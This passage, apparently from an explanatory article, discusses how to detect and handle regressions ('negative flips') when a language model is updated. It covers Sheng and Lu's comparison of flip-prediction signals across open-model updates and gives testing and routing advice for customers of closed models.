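When nobody can retrain the new version, another option is to guess which of its answers are negative flips and use the old version for those requests. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for spotting such flips on five main updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

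On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 was 0.6 points less accurate than Llama 3, but it wrongly answered 29% of the questions Llama 3 had answered correctly. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero, and chose an option without reasoning first, so some of these new errors probably came from near ties between options or from guesses.

Some signals use only one version, such as its confidence or the gap between its top two options. Others compare the versions. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much less likely the old version finds the new version's answer:

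likelihood drift = average of −log(old probability) − average of −log(new probability),

with both averages taken over the tokens of the new answer. Another signal is the KL divergence between the two versions' probabilities at each token. Representation drift compares the numbers inside the two models as they process the same text.

A signal can seem useful only because it repeats information already in the new version's confidence. Sheng and Lu therefore used an added-value test, in which they fitted one simple model to predict flips from that confidence alone and another to predict them from both the confidence and the signal. They then compared the two models' AUCs on questions held back from the fitting. A higher AUC for the second model means that the signal helps predict flips beyond what confidence alone can do.

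On multiple-choice questions, the other practical signals rarely improved on confidence, which had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 among MMLU-Pro questions that the old version had got right. On the harder of the two mathematics tests, likelihood drift raised the AUC by 0.06 to 0.08 for three updates and made almost no difference for the other two. On one of the programming tests, it helped for four of the five updates. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several was seldom better than using the best one. The programming results are rough because each test had only 10 to 40 flips per update.

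These tests used only questions that the old version had answered correctly, but in real use nobody knows which questions those are. Without that filter, the AUC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong. Comparing the two versions' probabilities for the answer options worked better, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.77. If the probabilities differ a lot, the answer has probably changed, but the difference doesn't show which version is right.

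Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version:

| Update and task | Flips caught by comparing versions | Flips caught by confidence | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

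Going back to the old version repairs a negative flip but undoes a positive one, so accuracy rises only if the selected requests include more negative flips than positive ones. The one clear gain, 1.8 points on HumanEval, is small. It amounts to three of the 164 problems, because going back repaired five negative flips and undid two positive ones. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, while a company would have to choose them in advance.

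### What users of a closed model can do

Most of these methods need a model's weights or internal scores, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide. Their customers can still choose when to switch versions, what to test and which version handles each request.

A customer can start by setting their software to request a specific dated version of the model, if the vendor offers one, so that the software won't move to a new version without warning. This only delays the update, and the servers that run the model may still change.

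The customer can use that time to test both versions on its own requests, with the same prompts, settings and scoring. The test set should include the requests that matter most and those that staff have built workarounds for. Each request should be run repeatedly, because one that succeeds 50 times out of 50 could still fail up to about 6% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1.5% takes about 200 successes in a row.

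If the updated model handles some requests worse, a new prompt may fix them. But the new prompt can cause flips of its own, so it needs testing on requests that nobody used while writing it.

A crude substitute for Sheng and Lu's signals is to run both versions for a while and review the requests on which they disagree. This catches every negative flip but misses the mistakes that both versions share. In the example with 1,000 questions, a person would have to review 208 to find the 80 negative flips. Running both versions also costs about twice as much, and for long answers someone has to decide what counts as a disagreement.

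If the old version is clearly better at one kind of request, the customer can keep sending those requests to it. Small differences aren't a good reason to do this. Suppose a customer tests 100 requests of each of 20 kinds, and 16% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Even if the two versions are equally good at every kind, about one of the 20 will show an accuracy gap of eight points or more by chance.

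People who use the model's answers also need to know how its errors have changed. Bansal and colleagues suggest explaining to users how an updated model differs, so that users have less to relearn by trial and error. The firm with the tax questions would tell its staff that the model now handles most tax cases correctly, and would tell them which other subjects need checking.

The old version can serve as a fallback only until the vendor retires it. Before then, the customer should save the old version's answers to the test requests, including the repeated tries, because nobody can collect them afterwards.
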